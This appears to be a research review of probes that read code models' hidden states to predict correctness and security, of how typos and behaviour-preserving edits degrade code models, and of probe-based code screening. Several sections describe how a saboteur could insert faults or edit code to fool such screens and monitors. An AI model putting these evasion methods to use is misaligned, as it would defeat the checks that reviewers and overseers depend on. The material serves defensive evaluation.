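The study did not include the reverse test, which would build a direction from ordinary failures and apply it to single-fault copies. This is the most important missing result for detecting sabotage. A saboteur can change one comparison or remove one check in a working program, leaving its style and structure intact. But a defender will usually build a direction from ordinary failures, because benchmarks and model outputs supply plenty of them.

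Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two numbers, the first reflecting the fault and the second reflecting style. If ordinary failures differ from correct programs by 2 in the first number and 6 in the second, an ordinary failure scores about 6.3 lower than a correct program along the mean difference. A sabotaged copy differs from the correct program only in the first number, again by 2, so it scores only about 0.6 lower. A threshold that catches ordinary failures would miss it. Real directions may be better or worse. The poor transfer from copies to ordinary failures does not settle how well a direction transfers from ordinary failures to copies, since transfer can be better one way than the other.

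The 83.3% result shows that hidden states contain information about small faults, so a defender could build a direction from faulty copies instead. But the experiment compared each faulty copy with its correct original, which a reviewer of new code does not have. A reviewer of a change to existing code can compare the old and new versions, but honest changes will also alter the score. The researchers also discarded every copy that passed the tests, treating it as equivalent to the original. A saboteur would look for faults that the tests miss, and no one has tested whether a correctness direction detects them.

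### Predictions made before the model writes any code

Simple cues are easier to study when a probe reads only the prompt, because no program is involved. In *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, Di Cicco (2026) reports an AUC of 0.955 for a probe of this kind, which predicts whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests. The model was Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 numbers in each hidden state, and the tasks came from LiveCodeBench.

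Harder contest problems tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe might simply have measured prompt length. To check this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction from the actual value. Suppose one number averages 1.0 in 200-token prompts and 2.0 in 600-token prompts. The line then predicts 1.5 for a 400-token prompt, and if the actual value is 1.8, the probe receives 0.3. Di Cicco fitted the lines using only the training tasks, so they contain no information from the test tasks.

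After this step, the probe still reached an AUC of 0.940, while length alone reached 0.720. Models that can capture curved relationships did no better with length alone. Another version of the study, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, has the lower values given earlier, such as 0.881 for the probe before the removal. The probe keeps most of its lead in both versions, but the differences suggest the exact values depend heavily on the setup.

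Removing the effect of prompt length leaves other cues, possibly including answer length. The model could write at most 768 tokens per attempt, and only 14.0% of its first attempts passed. Judging from Di Cicco's data-cleaning figures, about 136 of the 382 failed attempts reached this limit. For these tasks, the probe may have predicted that the model would run out of tokens, which is useful to know but has little to do with whether its reasoning was correct.

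The same method removed much more of another signal. Di Cicco gave the model its failed code and the error message, and measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed from the first attempt to the repair. The average changes before successful and unsuccessful repairs differed by a vector of length 14.22, compared with 4.31 when the labels were shuffled. But successful repairs tended to follow shorter programs and different types of error. After Di Cicco removed the linear effects of program length, error type and prompt growth, the vector's length fell to 7.13, compared with 3.77 for shuffled labels. About half of the original difference was therefore due to visible features of the repair prompt.

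The words in a task description predict success better than its length does. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether at least one of five attempts at a LiveCodeBench task would pass. They compared the probes with a predictor that uses only the words in the prompt, giving more weight to rare ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B, the probes reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word-based predictor and 0.64 and 0.61 for length alone. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons step by step before answering, the word-based predictor did slightly better than the probe (0.83 compared with 0.81).

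These results suggest that beating a predictor based on length alone is too easy a test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a probe is evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the strongest predictor based on features of the prompt. By this standard, the probe's advantage for Qwen2.5-Coder is 0.05 or 0.06 instead of almost 0.3, and there is none for the DeepSeek model. Di Cicco did not test a word-based predictor.

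The signal before generation may also become less useful as models reason longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high on mathematics problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of the loss, so at least some of the information was still present in a form the linear probe could not detect. On LiveCodeBench, the linear probe's AUC for this model was only 0.67 to 0.71 across effort levels.

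None of these probes can judge a particular program, since the score is the same whatever code follows the prompt. Campos and colleagues compared two probes on Qwen3-Coder, one that used only the problem and one that also used the code. Over all programs, their AUCs were about the same, at 0.891 and 0.895. Among programs for the same problem, the first probe fell to 0.514, which is close to guessing, and the second to 0.620. With gpt-oss-20b, the probe that used the code reached 0.781 among programs for the same problem, but this fell to 0.623 when the programming language changed. A score from the prompt therefore offers no protection against someone who submits faulty code for an easy task.

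Comparing answers to the same question does not remove every cue either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with models that run their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, a probe combined with simpler features picked the correct one in 69% of pairs, compared with 52% for the simpler features alone. But in a second set of 237 pairs, the conclusion came later in the correct answer 78% of the time, and the signal tracked this difference in timing.

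### What a probe can decode and what the model uses

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a model's later layers may never use the information a probe finds in a hidden state. To test whether they do, researchers must intervene by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used short Python programs that output a single digit to measure the gap between the layer where the correct answer can first be decoded and the layer where the model can first use it. At each layer, they trained a probe to predict the correct digit from the hidden state at the last token. They then copied the same hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe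 could decode the correct digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. For some programs, the model never became able to use the digit and gave a wrong answer. Reinserting the earlier hidden state near the last layers recovered the correct digit in 22 to 38% of these cases, which shows that the information had been present but unused in those cases.

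How a program was written affected the second stage more than the first. Chen, Guo and colleagues compared loops with programs that wrote out the same steps one by one. The probe could decode the answer at a similar depth in both, but the model more often failed to use it in the written-out version. An edit like this, which preserves behaviour, could therefore mislead the model while leaving the information available to a probe. That is encouraging for defenders, although the probe predicted a program's output, not its correctness.

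In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used an autoencoder to split the hidden state into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by their contribution to the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe affected the probe's score more than those that ranked high in both. Hidden states can therefore change in ways that mislead a probe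 while the model's answers stay mostly the same.

How researchers train a probe can make such mismatches more likely. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that, with limited data, a direction the network doesn't use can still correlate slightly by chance with the property of interest. For probes that predict a number, the paper recommends limiting the size of the weights and choosing the limit by how well interventions along the direction work. Di Cicco also limited the probe's weights, but chose the limit by prediction accuracy alone.

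A model can rely on an internal signal that is a poor guide to whether code is correct. Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that determines a model's yes-or-no verdict on a program. They copied that part from the model's run on one program into its run on another and checked whether the verdict carried over. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, it did in 91 to 95% of cases. But a probe limited to the same part could barely predict whether the verdict was right when the programming language changed, with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58. The probe had picked up the model's verdict, which was often wrong.

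With Qwen3-Coder, the same method did help predict whether the verdict was right. When the programming language changed, the limited probe reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the whole hidden state. But it had no significant advantage over the best ordinary method for predicting whether the program itself was correct. A team that only screens code therefore doesn't need evidence that the model uses the signal, as long as the score holds up on new data, but steering does require that evidence, because adding a vector that the model doesn't use will not improve its code.

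### Cues that an attacker can change

An attacker can alter any cue that changes the score without changing whether the code is correct. If long programs score higher, an attacker can add harmless lines to a faulty program. If the score reflects authorship, the attacker can imitate the style of reference solutions. An attacker could also make correct code score badly, so that reviewers waste time on false alarms or stop trusting the score. These attacks follow from the way directions work, but none of the experiments described here tested them.

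Who can use a cue depends on where it appears. Contributors control the length, names, comments and layout of their code, and whoever writes the prompt controls the wording of the task. The defender chooses the scoring prompt, the layer and the token position. Keeping these choices secret, like keeping contrast pairs secret, offers limited protection because an attacker with the same open model can try many setups and look for edits that raise the score in most of them.

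Defenders can reduce the influence of cues they know about. Di Cicco's removal step works for anything a team can measure, such as program length or the number of comments. It removes only the linear effects of measured cues, so an attacker could still exploit a nonlinear effect or an unmeasured cue. A team can also choose contrast pairs in which the cue is equally common on both sides, for instance by having the same model write or rewrite both programs. Neither method has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

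## Testing a code model with altered prompts and code

Edits that change a program's score without changing its correctness may also change the code a model writes or its answers about what a program does. An attacker could exploit this, but similar changes also arise in ordinary work, when developers mistype prompts, rename variables or leave outdated comments in their code. A team can measure the risk by giving the model an original input and many altered versions of it, then comparing the results.

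### What to change and what to keep constant

Liu and colleagues sort alterations by what they change (code, task description or comments) and by size (a character, a word, or a whole sentence or statement). The older models they tested were most robust to sentence-level changes and had serious trouble with word-level ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes ReCode, an early benchmark of this kind with more than 30 natural changes to descriptions, names, syntax and layout.

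The comparison is fair only if the correct answer stays the same. A typo in a task description usually leaves the task clear, but a typo in the surrounding code can make the program invalid. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) therefore adds typos only to the docstring, the text inside a function that describes what it should do. Even there, a typo that changes a digit in a worked example can make the example contradict the rest of the description.

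Edits to code must preserve its behaviour, which is easy to get wrong. Hort et al. (2025), in *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, checked 39 published edits that were supposed to preserve behaviour and found that 23 of them changed it. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, give the example of swapping the two sides of *a* + *b*. This is harmless if they are numbers, but if *a* is the text "ab" and *b* is "c", the result changes from "abc" to "cab". To check their own 14 kinds of edit, the researchers applied each one everywhere it fitted in three software projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which had the same outcome as before. This is good evidence that the edits preserve behaviour, but not proof, because tests can miss differences.

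### Counting changed results in both directions

An edit can break a correct result or repair a wrong one, and a team should count the two separately:

break rate = results that were right and became wrong / results that were right,

repair rate = results that were wrong and became right / results that were wrong.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and an edit makes it fail 8 of those and solve 6 of the other 20. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, although 14 results changed. The break rate is 10% (8 of 80) and the repair rate is 30% (6 of 20).

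Some results would change without any edit, because most models' output is partly random. One remedy is to run the model at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable token every time. Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs for each unaltered prompt at this setting, and the test results differed among the three in only 2 of 324 cases. To test the model at its usual settings, the team has to run both the original and the altered input several times and check whether the results differ by more than chance would produce.

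The figure for "working and secure" code can fall simply because code stops working, even if its security hasn't changed. Sternfeld and colleagues therefore separately counted cases in which the code worked as before and only its security changed.

### How one character can remove a security check

Sternfeld and colleagues applied random changes to the prompts of CWEval, which has separate tests for function and security that made this count possible. They tested CodeLlama (70B), DeepSeek-Coder (33B) and Qwen3-Coder (30B) on tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each token in a prompt, they made 18 altered versions of the prompt: six with one character replaced by a random letter, six with three characters replaced, and six with the whole token replaced by a similar one. The prompts had 100 to 146 tokens on average, so there were roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions per task.

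One task asks for the archive-unpacking function described at the start. Its prompt says that the function should return "True" if the extraction succeeds and "otherwise," return "False" if an error occurs. With this prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote the version that checks the file paths. When the researchers replaced the comma after "otherwise" with the letter V, the model wrote the version without the check. The altered sentence specifies only return values, so a developer would have no reason to expect the typo to affect security.

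In another case, the researchers changed three letters in a C++ prompt about listing a folder's contents, turning "path" into "LotY". With the original prompt, Qwen3-Coder passed the folder name to the listing program as a separate value. With the altered prompt, it inserted the name into a command line without quotation marks, so anyone who chose the folder name could run their own commands. Changes sometimes improved the code. When the researchers altered "user ID" in a different prompt, Qwen3-Coder often added a check on the ID that it had previously left out.

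Overall, the changes did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the steadiest. The size of the change made little difference, so a single wrong letter did about as much damage as a replaced word. The researchers called a task affected if at least 10 versions, less than 1% of the total, changed its result, so almost any particular typo may still leave an affected task's result unchanged. In Python, the changes affected many tasks but rarely changed each one's result, while in Go they affected few tasks but changed their results often.

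Changes near the middle of the prompt did the most harm on average. At most positions, only a few of the 18 versions had any effect, so a tester who tries one typo per word will miss most failures. Positions where nearly every version changed the result were often in the worked examples. Some of those failures may not show fragility, because changing an example can change the task.

The findings held at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs for each prompt and a statistical test for each change. They also held for two other models, gpt-oss (120B) and Qwen2.5-Coder (3B). The larger model was generally more sensitive to the changes, but the smaller one wrote less secure code to begin with, so its code had less room to get worse.

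### What the hidden state reveals before generation

Sternfeld and colleagues' probes predict whether an altered prompt will lead to working and secure code. The researchers trained one probe for each combination of model, language and task, but left out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the changes had an effect. The average AUC was about 0.70 for each model, but AUC varied widely between weakness types.

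The probes did best on missing input handling, with an AUC of 0.830 for command injection (the weakness in the folder-listing case) and 0.749 for the archive task. They did worse on insecure defaults, where the fix is usually a single safer value, such as a longer encryption key. The AUC was 0.588 for one of these, a failure to verify digital signatures properly.

| What the probe predicts | Missing input handling | Insecure defaults |
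|---|---|---|
| Code works and is secure | 0.753 | 0.674 |
| Code works | 0.731 | 0.675 |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model determines a function's overall structure, including whether it will contain a check, before it starts writing, but sets individual values only when it reaches them in the code. If so, when the probe warns of a missing check before generation, a team could reword the prompt or add a security instruction. The team would have to look for insecure defaults during or after generation.

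Two exceptions support this explanation. The fix for weak AES encryption nominally changes a single value but takes several statements, and its AUC was 0.761. The fix for XPath injection, an attack on database-like queries, changes only the query text, and its AUC was 0.640 although it belongs to the input-handling group.

The second row of the table weakens the case, because the gap between the groups was still 0.056 when the probes predicted only whether the code worked, compared with 0.079 for working and secure code. The sets of weaknesses in the two rows differ slightly, but most of the gap may come from how predictable the tasks are in general. The researchers also sorted the weaknesses into groups by hand. As a better test, they propose training probes on hidden states during generation to see whether insecure defaults become easier to predict. Wendlinger and colleagues found that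 hidden states often reflect a flaw while the model writes it, which makes that result plausible but does not show that the two groups differ.

### Predicting what altered code does

A model that reviews or repairs code has to work out what the code does. Researchers test this by giving the model a function and an input and asking it to predict the output. Running the function gives the correct answer, so no one has to judge what it should be. The edits made to prompts and code in these tests could also matter for attacks on models that judge code, although predicting an output is a different task from finding a fault.

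In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered 800 short functions from CRUXEval and 479 questions from LiveCodeBench. They ran each altered program to confirm that its output had not changed. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for 17 models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to answer without reasoning first.

| Change to the code | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Generic names for functions and variables | 4.6 |
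| Conditions in a roundabout form | 1.6 |
| Added code that has no effect | 6.5 |
| All three of these together | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | 13.5 |
| Misleading printed messages | 13.3 |
| Comments with a wrong hint about the result | 11.1 |

Misleading text did about as much harm as the three structural changes combined. Renaming mattered much more on LiveCodeBench (8.2 points) than on CRUXEval (2.4 points), where the functions already have uninformative names. This suggests that the models partly guessed the code's purpose from names.

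Misleading comments don't always lower the score. Lam and colleagues also tested models on input prediction, where the model has to find an input that produces a given output, and misleading comments raised accuracy by about 4% relative to its original value. Several inputs can be correct, and the comments seem to have steered models toward an easy one. A higher score after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the model understood the code better.

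Telling a model to ignore comments helped little when the model answered directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on LiveCodeBench with misleading comments rose only from 45.7 to 45.9%. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 70.2 to 82.1% when it also reasoned step by step, still below its 92.1% on code without the comments. Removing comments before the model reads the code would be more reliable, but would also remove useful ones. It would leave misleading text in print statements, which are part of the program.

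### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning step by step reduced the loss of accuracy in most cases. For the 17 models, the combined structural changes removed 24.6% of the original accuracy when the models answered directly and 14.6% when they reasoned first. For wrong hints, the loss fell from 19.7% to 6.2%.

Lam and colleagues also tested three models with built-in reasoning: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The combined structural changes lowered their scores by less than 2 points. Wrong hints lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by at most 2.3 points, but o3-mini lost up to 28.4 points on LiveCodeBench at its high reasoning setting. At the low setting it lost 19.6 points, so reasoning for longer made it more likely to be misled by the false hint. The hints also lengthened the models' reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's average answer on LiveCodeBench grew from 906 to 2,597 tokens, and in a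 few cases QwQ-32B produced more than 32,000.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, report much larger drops. They used the same two benchmarks and five kinds of edit: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping the two branches of a condition, turning "for" loops into "while" loops, and unrolling loops, which means writing out the last one or two iterations separately. The revised version of their paper covers nine models. On LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 predicted every output correctly for the original programs but only 29.6% after loop unrolling. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0%.

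These figures probably exaggerate the effect. After loop unrolling, all nine models kept between 24 and 33% of their original score, although some were far better than others. Such different models are unlikely to lose similar shares by coincidence, but they would if only about 30% of the programs contained a suitable loop and the others counted as wrong. The researchers also made up to two altered versions of each program and counted programs rather than versions, so a model may have had two chances to be right. That could explain why renaming seemed to improve the score of SemCoder, a small code model, from 48.0 to 62.4%.

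Comparisons between models avoid this problem because the models were all tested on the same programs. After renaming, GPT-5.2 was right on 98.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs and Gemini 3 on 68.1%. Gemini 3 must therefore have failed on the renamed versions of at least 30% of the programs, all of which it had solved in their original form.

### Results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about these two models. They restructured the CRUXEval programs, for instance by swapping branches or adding code that never runs. In a separate test, they replaced the variable names with common names from other projects.

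| Model | Original | Restructured | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

Renaming lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than 1 point here, while Orvalho and Kwiatkowska measured a fall from 76.8% to 66.2% on the same benchmark. The scores on the original programs differ by more than 22 points, so the set-up must have a large effect. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska allowed five minutes per program, including repeated attempts, which may have cut off some of Gemini's answers.

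GPT-5.2's drop may be due more to the benchmark than to the edits. Spiess and colleagues also altered the programs' inputs while leaving the code unchanged, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6%. When they added instructions about data types and possible errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the altered ones. The gap closed because accuracy on the original inputs fell. The new instructions caused some of the errors, since the model now sometimes predicted a crash that did not happen. But CRUXEval has been public since 2024, so GPT-5.2 may also have memorised many answers to the questions in their usual wording.

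The researchers used default settings, under which GPT-5.2 may have reasoned very little before answering. That could explain why the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did better on altered programs. But training a model to reason doesn't always prevent a drop in performance. Two open Nemotron models, which Nvidia trained to reason about code, each lost about 10 points on the restructured programs.

A team can learn more about a code model by testing it on several inputs per program than on one. Spiess and colleagues tested each program with its original input and ten others. GPT-5.2 was right about 81% of the time, but it was right on every tested variant for only 56% of the programs, compared with 97% for Gemini 3 Pro.

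### Coding agents in rewritten projects

Short functions are a poor substitute for real projects, where an agent can search the code, run tests and correct its mistakes. Mahmud and colleagues tested agents on 54 tasks, each to fix a reported problem in an existing project. They ran four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5) in two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, on two benchmarks, which gave 16 set-ups.

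For each altered version of a project, the researchers picked three of their 14 edits at random. The edits typically affected about 7% of the lines. Each agent worked 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. The repeated runs on the original show how much the agent's success varies by chance.

The share of solved tasks fell in 13 of the 16 set-ups, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-Bench Pro, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. With OpenCode on the same benchmark, though, Opus was the least affected of the four models. A team therefore needs to test the agent it uses, because a model that is robust in one set-up may not be robust in another.

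Some edits copied text from the problem report into code that had no effect. In one run, this misled Opus when it searched the project for the relevant code. Other agents noticed the strange code and either restored the previous version of the project or cleaned up the code while fixing the problem. Even successful runs cost up to 23% more.

These drops are much smaller than those for output prediction, probably because agents can test their work. They are also averages over random edits, and Mahmud and colleagues note that an attacker who selected the most harmful versions could only do more damage. Newer models than the four tested are now available, so these results should serve as a starting point for a team's own tests. If those tests reveal a problem, fine-tuning on altered inputs may help.

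### Choosing which inputs to test first

Testing thousands of altered prompts takes a lot of computing, because the model has to write a program for each one and the team has to run it. A probe needs only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a team could use one to score every altered prompt, then generate and test code only for those with the highest predicted risk.

Nobody appears to have measured how much work this would save with a code model. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports the closest result. The researchers looked for prompts in AIRBench, a safety benchmark, that caused no failure in five attempts but did cause one in later attempts. They ranked the prompts by their text and by vectors representing their content. The top 10% contained 25.4% of these hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with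 10% for random selection.

A rough calculation suggests a similar benefit from the probes of Sternfeld and colleagues. It assumes that 10% of the altered prompts lead to bad code, and that the probe scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The tenth of the prompts scored as riskiest would then contain about 32% of the failures with an AUC of 0.753, and about 23% with an AUC of 0.674.

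This leaves out the testing needed to train the probe. Sternfeld and colleagues trained each probe on 80% of the altered versions of a single task, so a team that copied their method would have to test most of the versions before the probe could help. To reduce testing substantially, a probe must work on new tasks. Di Cicco's probe does, but it predicts which tasks the model will fail, and the model would fail many of those even with the original prompt. Subtracting the probe's score for the original prompt from its score for the altered prompt might isolate the effect of the change, but this is untested.

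Testing the riskiest prompts first also inflates the measured failure rate. In the example with an AUC of 0.753, 32% of the tested prompts would fail, although the true rate is 10%. A team that wants to know the true rate should also test a random sample.

An attacker with a copy of the weights could rank inputs the same way and save as much work. This may help the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker might need only one failure, while the defender has to find as many as possible. But the attacker could also find the same failures by running the copy and examining the code it writes, so the signal would only speed up the search. This use remains an inference. The defender's best protection is to run security tests on the generated code even when the prompt looks harmless. In the archive task, CWEval's security test caught the missing check without any information about the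 typo that caused it.

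## Screening code with the signal, and code altered to pass the screen

A team can screen code with a correctness score taken from a model's hidden states. It can have a model write several programs for the same task and keep the one that scores highest. It can also set a threshold and either block programs that score below it or send them to a person, a test run or a stronger model. If a closed model writes the code, the team can have an open model read it and take the score from the open model's hidden states. Each use becomes less reliable if someone can edit faulty code until it scores like correct code.

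### Ranking several attempts at the same task

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues tested the first use with ten programs per task from each of their four models, generated at a temperature of 1 so that the attempts would differ. They measured the result as

pass@rank-*k* = tasks with a passing program among the *k* highest-scoring ones / all tasks.

If only the third- and seventh-ranked programs for a task pass, the task counts as a failure for *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 and a success for *k* = 3 and above. The value for *k* = 1 matters most to a team that wants to use one program automatically.

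The table shows pass@rank-1 for a random choice, for directions built from three sources of contrast pairs, and for RankEF, the trained ranker that reads only a program's text.

| Benchmark and model | Random | Same benchmark | MBPP+ | Invented tasks | RankEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Mistral | 38.0% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 41.3% | 35.5% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5% | 85.1% | 28.1% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
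| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 35.5% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 31.4% | 34.7% |
| HumanEval, OpenCoder | 76.9% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 80.2% | 75.2% |
| BigCodeBench, Mistral | 3.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| BigCodeBench, CodeLlama | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| BigCodeBench, OpenCoder | 7.6% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.2% |

On BigCodeBench, the directions built from that benchmark did worse than a random choice for all four models. The difference was only eight of the 367 tasks for Mistral and three for each of the others, and the researchers report that few of their comparisons were statistically significant. The results don't show that these directions do harm, but they give no reason to use the directions for this purpose.

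Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave this out of their summary, which reports that the best kind of direction improved on a single attempt by an average of 51.1% on BigCodeBench, compared with 32.5% for random selection. These averages appear to cover several values of *k*. If so, almost two-thirds of the improvement came from looking at more programs. At *k* = 1, the best direction solved fewer tasks than a single attempt at a temperature of 0.2 (7.1% against 7.4% for Qwen, and 8.4% against 11.4% for OpenCoder). A team would also not know in advance which direction was the best.

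The same directions had found the correct program in 50 to 56% of cases when the choice was between a reference solution and three failed programs by other models. In the ranking experiment, one model wrote all ten programs, so a direction that partly measures authorship gains no advantage from it. The directions from invented tasks, where one model wrote both programs in each pair, had been the least reliable on BigCodeBench in the earlier test, but here they beat the random choice in six of the eight rows. This reversal fits the authorship explanation, and the researchers also suggest that the origin of the programs may matter.

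The largest gain in the table is Qwen's on HumanEval, where ranking raised the result from 64.5% to 85.1%. But a single attempt at the lower temperature also solved 85.1% of the tasks, so ranking only made up for the errors that the higher temperature had introduced. Ranking did help Mistral, which reached 41.3% compared with 34.7% for a single attempt.

Ranking helps more when a developer will look at several programs. For Mistral on HumanEval, the top five included a passing program in 64.5% of tasks, close to the 67.8% for all ten. RankEF's top five did so in 59.5% of tasks. The developer still has to work out which of the five is correct.

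RankEF took 172 hours to set up, during which the researchers generated and tested half a million programs, while a direction takes seconds to build. RankEF was still not consistently better. It beat random choice for all four models on BigCodeBench but for only one on HumanEval. Directions from the same benchmark beat RankEF for three models on HumanEval and for none on BigCodeBench. The direction's clear advantage is therefore that it is quicker to build, which makes it practical for a team to build several and test each one on the team's own tasks.

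### Blocking or escalating low-scoring code

Ranking compares programs for the same task, so it doesn't matter if scores are higher for some tasks than for others, but a threshold has to work for all tasks. The classifiers trained on test results classify single programs as correct or incorrect, but no study described here has measured how a threshold on a correctness signal performs in a real review process.

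Suppose a screen checks 1,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty, and flags 80% of the faulty functions and 10% of the correct ones. It would flag 80 faulty functions and 90 correct ones, so fewer than half of its 170 flags would be right. The other 20 faulty functions would pass.

Blocking all 170 flagged functions would reject 90 correct ones. Sending them to reviewers makes better use of the screen, because reviewers check 170 functions instead of 1,000 and can find up to 80 of the 100 faults. The benefit depends on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 1,000 functions were faulty, the same screen would flag 107 functions, only 8 of them faulty.

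The assumed rates are also better than most measured ones. If the scores of faulty and correct functions follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate requires an AUC of about 0.93. Campos and colleagues measured 0.79 for their better model on code in a new programming language. With that AUC and the same false-alarm rate, the screen would catch about 44 of the 100 faults. With an AUC of 0.62, which their probe reached when comparing programs for the same problem, it would catch about 20.

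The main argument for accepting such error rates in a first check is that probes need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reviews similar proposals for detecting misuse of a model, where a probe replaces a second language model that would read the full output. This supports the compute argument for code as well, but detecting misuse is a different problem, so its error rates don't apply to code.

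Deliberate evasion makes the figures worse. The table assumes that edits hide half of the faults the screen would otherwise have caught.

| Situation | Faults caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Faults passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 80 | 90 | 47% | 20 |
| Edits hide half of the detectable faults | 40 | 90 | 31% | 60 |
| Same edits, threshold raised to catch 80 again | 80 | 383 | 17% | 20 |

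The last row again assumes bell curves. Raising the threshold restores the team's detection rate, but reviewers have to check 463 functions, and five out of six flags are false alarms.

An attacker is more likely to submit one sabotaged function than to edit a hundred. If that function passes, the overall error rates hardly change, so a team can't use them to tell whether someone is evading the screen. The team has to test edited code separately.

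### An open model as reviewer of another model's code

Many teams use closed coding agents, whose hidden states they can't read. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) tested whether an open model could review the code instead. The study used a security signal, so it is indirect evidence about correctness.

Wiryadi trained one linear probe for each of five open models, using pairs of Python functions from before and after a security fix. The pairs covered four types of weakness, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Wiryadi then tested the probes on 234 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in real projects, none of which belonged to the four training types. In 147 cases, the fix changed only one function, so the two versions could be compared directly. Wiryadi measured how often the probe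 gave the vulnerable version a higher risk score than the fixed one, where guessing would give 50%.

For the comparison figures, Wiryadi asked the same model whether the function is vulnerable and read the probability of "Yes". Wiryadi did this without examples, with a few examples, and after having the model reason step by step.

| Reviewer model | No examples | Few examples | After reasoning | Probe |
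|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.8% | 44.5% | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 33.6% | 35.4% | 44.7% | 60.8% |
| Devstral-Small | 48.6% | 45.6% | 53.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 50.3% | 49.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% |

The probe beat guessing for every model, and the 95% confidence intervals for the five models span about 53% to 74%. It also had the highest value in every row, but its advantage over the probability after reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-Coder gave the fixed function the higher risk in about two-thirds of cases, possibly because a fix often adds code for handling dangerous input, which makes the danger easier to notice.

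The models' written verdicts were much less useful than the probabilities they assigned to them. The models gave the same answer for the vulnerable and the fixed function in 72 to 97% of cases. A team that can only read the final "Yes" or "No" therefore loses information that the probabilities would provide, even without a probe.

Reviewers of new code don't have a corrected version to compare it with. The closest they come is reviewing a change that makes a secure function vulnerable. The score would presumably move in the right direction in about two out of three such cases, but harmless changes would move it too. Wiryadi reports results with a fixed threshold only for the weakness types used in training, where accuracy was 72 to 77%. If accuracy were 76% for both secure and vulnerable functions, the screen in the example would catch 76 faults and raise 216 false alarms.

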